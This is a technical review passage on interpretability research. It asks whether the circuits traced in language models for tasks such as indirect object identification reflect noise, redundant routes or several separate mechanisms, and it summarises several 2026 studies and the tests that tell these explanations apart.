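Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task. Their search adjusts a switch on every edge until a small set of edges can do the task while all the others send zeros. It then repeats with a penalty for reusing edges. On IOI, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Twenty such searches produced circuits with only 11 edges in common.

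Chen and colleagues also prove that such alternatives should exist if the edges' contributions to the answer roughly add up. Suppose the model picks the right name whenever the contributions total more than 1, and four edges contribute 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The first two total 1.2 and so do the last two, so either pair is enough, and the pairs share no edges. A large network has so many possible sets of edges that many of these coincidences are bound to occur. Retrained lending models that reach the same decisions from different features are a similar case, but here all the alternatives are inside one model.

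A circuit that works alone may still play little part in the full model. The search rewards any set of edges that makes the right name more probable than the wrong one, and guessing would achieve that half the time. Using another search method, Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues compared this goal with the stricter one of matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The stricter goal raised the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits from 0.064 to 0.340. Some of the variety among circuits therefore arises because the looser goal requires them to reproduce very little of the model's behavior.

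The paper also understates how strongly the 11 shared edges support a common core. Twenty random edge sets as large as the circuits would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges alone produced the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues narrowed them down to three edges that produced it 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, so patching one edge at a time would have missed all three.

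When the researchers banned all three edges, the search could no longer find a good circuit for IOI as a whole. It could still find one for prompts where the right name comes first, and another for prompts where it comes second.

### Prompts that use different mechanisms

Name order also matters in the full model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt by finding the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters based on the prompts' wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such clusters prompt families.

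In both of GPT-2's clusters, the same head copies the right name to the end of the sentence, but different signals direct it to that name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark Kelly with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal cannot identify it, so the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. Two circuits can therefore use the same head differently, and comparing their components would not reveal this. A language model wrote the labels, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive. They did not test whether circuits from one cluster work on prompts from the other.

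Wu and colleagues found a similar division in how GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects. They traced circuits for 1,000 individual prompts built from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. Noise alone would not sort circuits by template, and the division remained under the researchers' more accurate scoring method. In one case, they took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, where it promoted singular verbs.

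Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between variants of the same task. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as indirect object identification (IOI) with two or three people, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Circuits sometimes performed much worse on the other variant. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall which object was in which box, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 out of 1 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

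The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When only one direction fails, one circuit may contain most of the other, as with rare and common words. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance differences in the test prompts but not for differences between repeated circuits for the same variant, so noise may explain some of the failures. The amount of overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

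Even a circuit that closely matches the model can mix several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues traced one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from a dataset that was half arithmetic and half questions about boxes. It scored 0.92 for matching the model on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, whereas a circuit traced from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. All but 2% of the mixed circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the circuits traced from a single task.

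To avoid such mixtures, Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar edge scores and trace one circuit per group. For the seven pairs that had failed both ways, this grouping mostly separated the variants, and in four of those pairs different circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than grouping prompts at random, so it seems to find only the clearest divisions.

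### How much depends on the analyst

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about the same model. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 Small with the IOI task, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour was mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread.

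The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, which applied to 41.1% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in the early layers. The next most common, which applied to 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed for 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges. The circuits are therefore more stable than a random control and contain information about the model. But 27.5% is still a high rate of disagreement for statements that a company might file with a regulator.

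Mahale also argues that these circuits are not interchangeable in the way Bayat Makou and colleagues describe. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, while chance alone would produce about 59.7%, given how often the circuits were right overall. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015.

This reply is inconclusive. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing, so little agreement could be expected among them. The larger circuits were up to 95% accurate and still made their few mistakes on different prompts, but that could happen even if they shared most of a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a different task, used one main method with a fixed threshold for each model, and checked that their circuits worked. The two results could both hold if careful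 repetition gives interchangeable circuits but a free choice of settings gives many that are not interchangeable.

*CIRCUS* (2026) shows how the analyst's choices affect a circuit by tracing it under many settings and reporting how often each edge appears. It sorts edges into core, contingent and noise. The frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes, and they can mislead when a model has redundant routes. If two routes are equally good and each run finds only one, the edges on each route appear in only half the runs, even though the model may use both routes.

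A circuit can also be stable without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, but that removing the circuit for one task damaged other tasks just as much. Circuits made of individual neurons had few neurons in common from one example to the next, but removing them damaged their own task far more than any other.

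### Separating noise, redundant routes and several mechanisms

The table shows what each explanation for a difference between two circuits predicts.

| Explanation | Tracing again on similar prompts | Running each circuit on the other's prompts | Disabling edges in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Edges change, but less so with more prompts or better scores | Both work, if they include the edges that matter | Edges that appear in only one run have little effect, even together |
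| Redundant routes | Different working routes can appear, even with unlimited data | Both work | Disabling one route does little, but disabling all of them stops the behaviour |
| Several mechanisms | Circuits agree within each kind of prompt | At least one fails | Disabling one mechanism affects only its own kind of prompt |

The transfer test distinguishes several mechanisms from noise and redundant routes, but only if the researcher also compares circuits traced repeatedly for the same kind of prompt. Otherwise, a badly traced circuit looks like a separate mechanism. To tell noise from redundant routes, the researcher has to disable several circuits at once in the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not do this for their copying circuits, and they say their results are consistent with redundancy inside the model but do not show it. Chen and colleagues ran a small test of this kind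 when they removed three edges singly and in pairs.

The experiments varied different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying rule unchanged, and the circuits mostly transferred. The evidence for separate mechanisms is much stronger when the order of two names or the position of an object changes, because this changes which cue identifies the answer. One model could have noise, redundancy and several mechanisms at the same time.

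### One circuit from one prompt

A single circuit from a single prompt allows none of these comparisons. If the circuit reproduces the model's output with all other edges disabled, its edges are sufficient for that prompt. Other sets of edges may also be sufficient, so a component's absence from the circuit is poor evidence that the model does not use it.

A circuit's score on one prompt can also be misleading when the model's output hardly differs between the original and corrupted prompts, because the score divides by that difference. If the difference is 0.01, a circuit that is off by 0.2 has an error of 20. For one prompt that Wu and colleagues traced, the error was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. Reporting the difference along with the score is therefore worthwhile.

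Anyone who can run the model can test the circuit on rewordings that weren't used to trace it, including some that change the order of names or facts. If the circuit fails, tracing several of those rewordings separately would help to show whether the original circuit was noisy or the model handles the rewordings differently. They can also disable the circuit in the full model. If the model still gives the same answer, it has another way to produce it.

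These checks matter most when somebody plans to act on the circuit. Suppose an auditor finds the circuit behind a harmful answer to one prompt and disables its edges. If the model has a redundant route, it may still give the same answer to that prompt. If it has several mechanisms, the answer may disappear for that prompt but return when a user rephrases the question.
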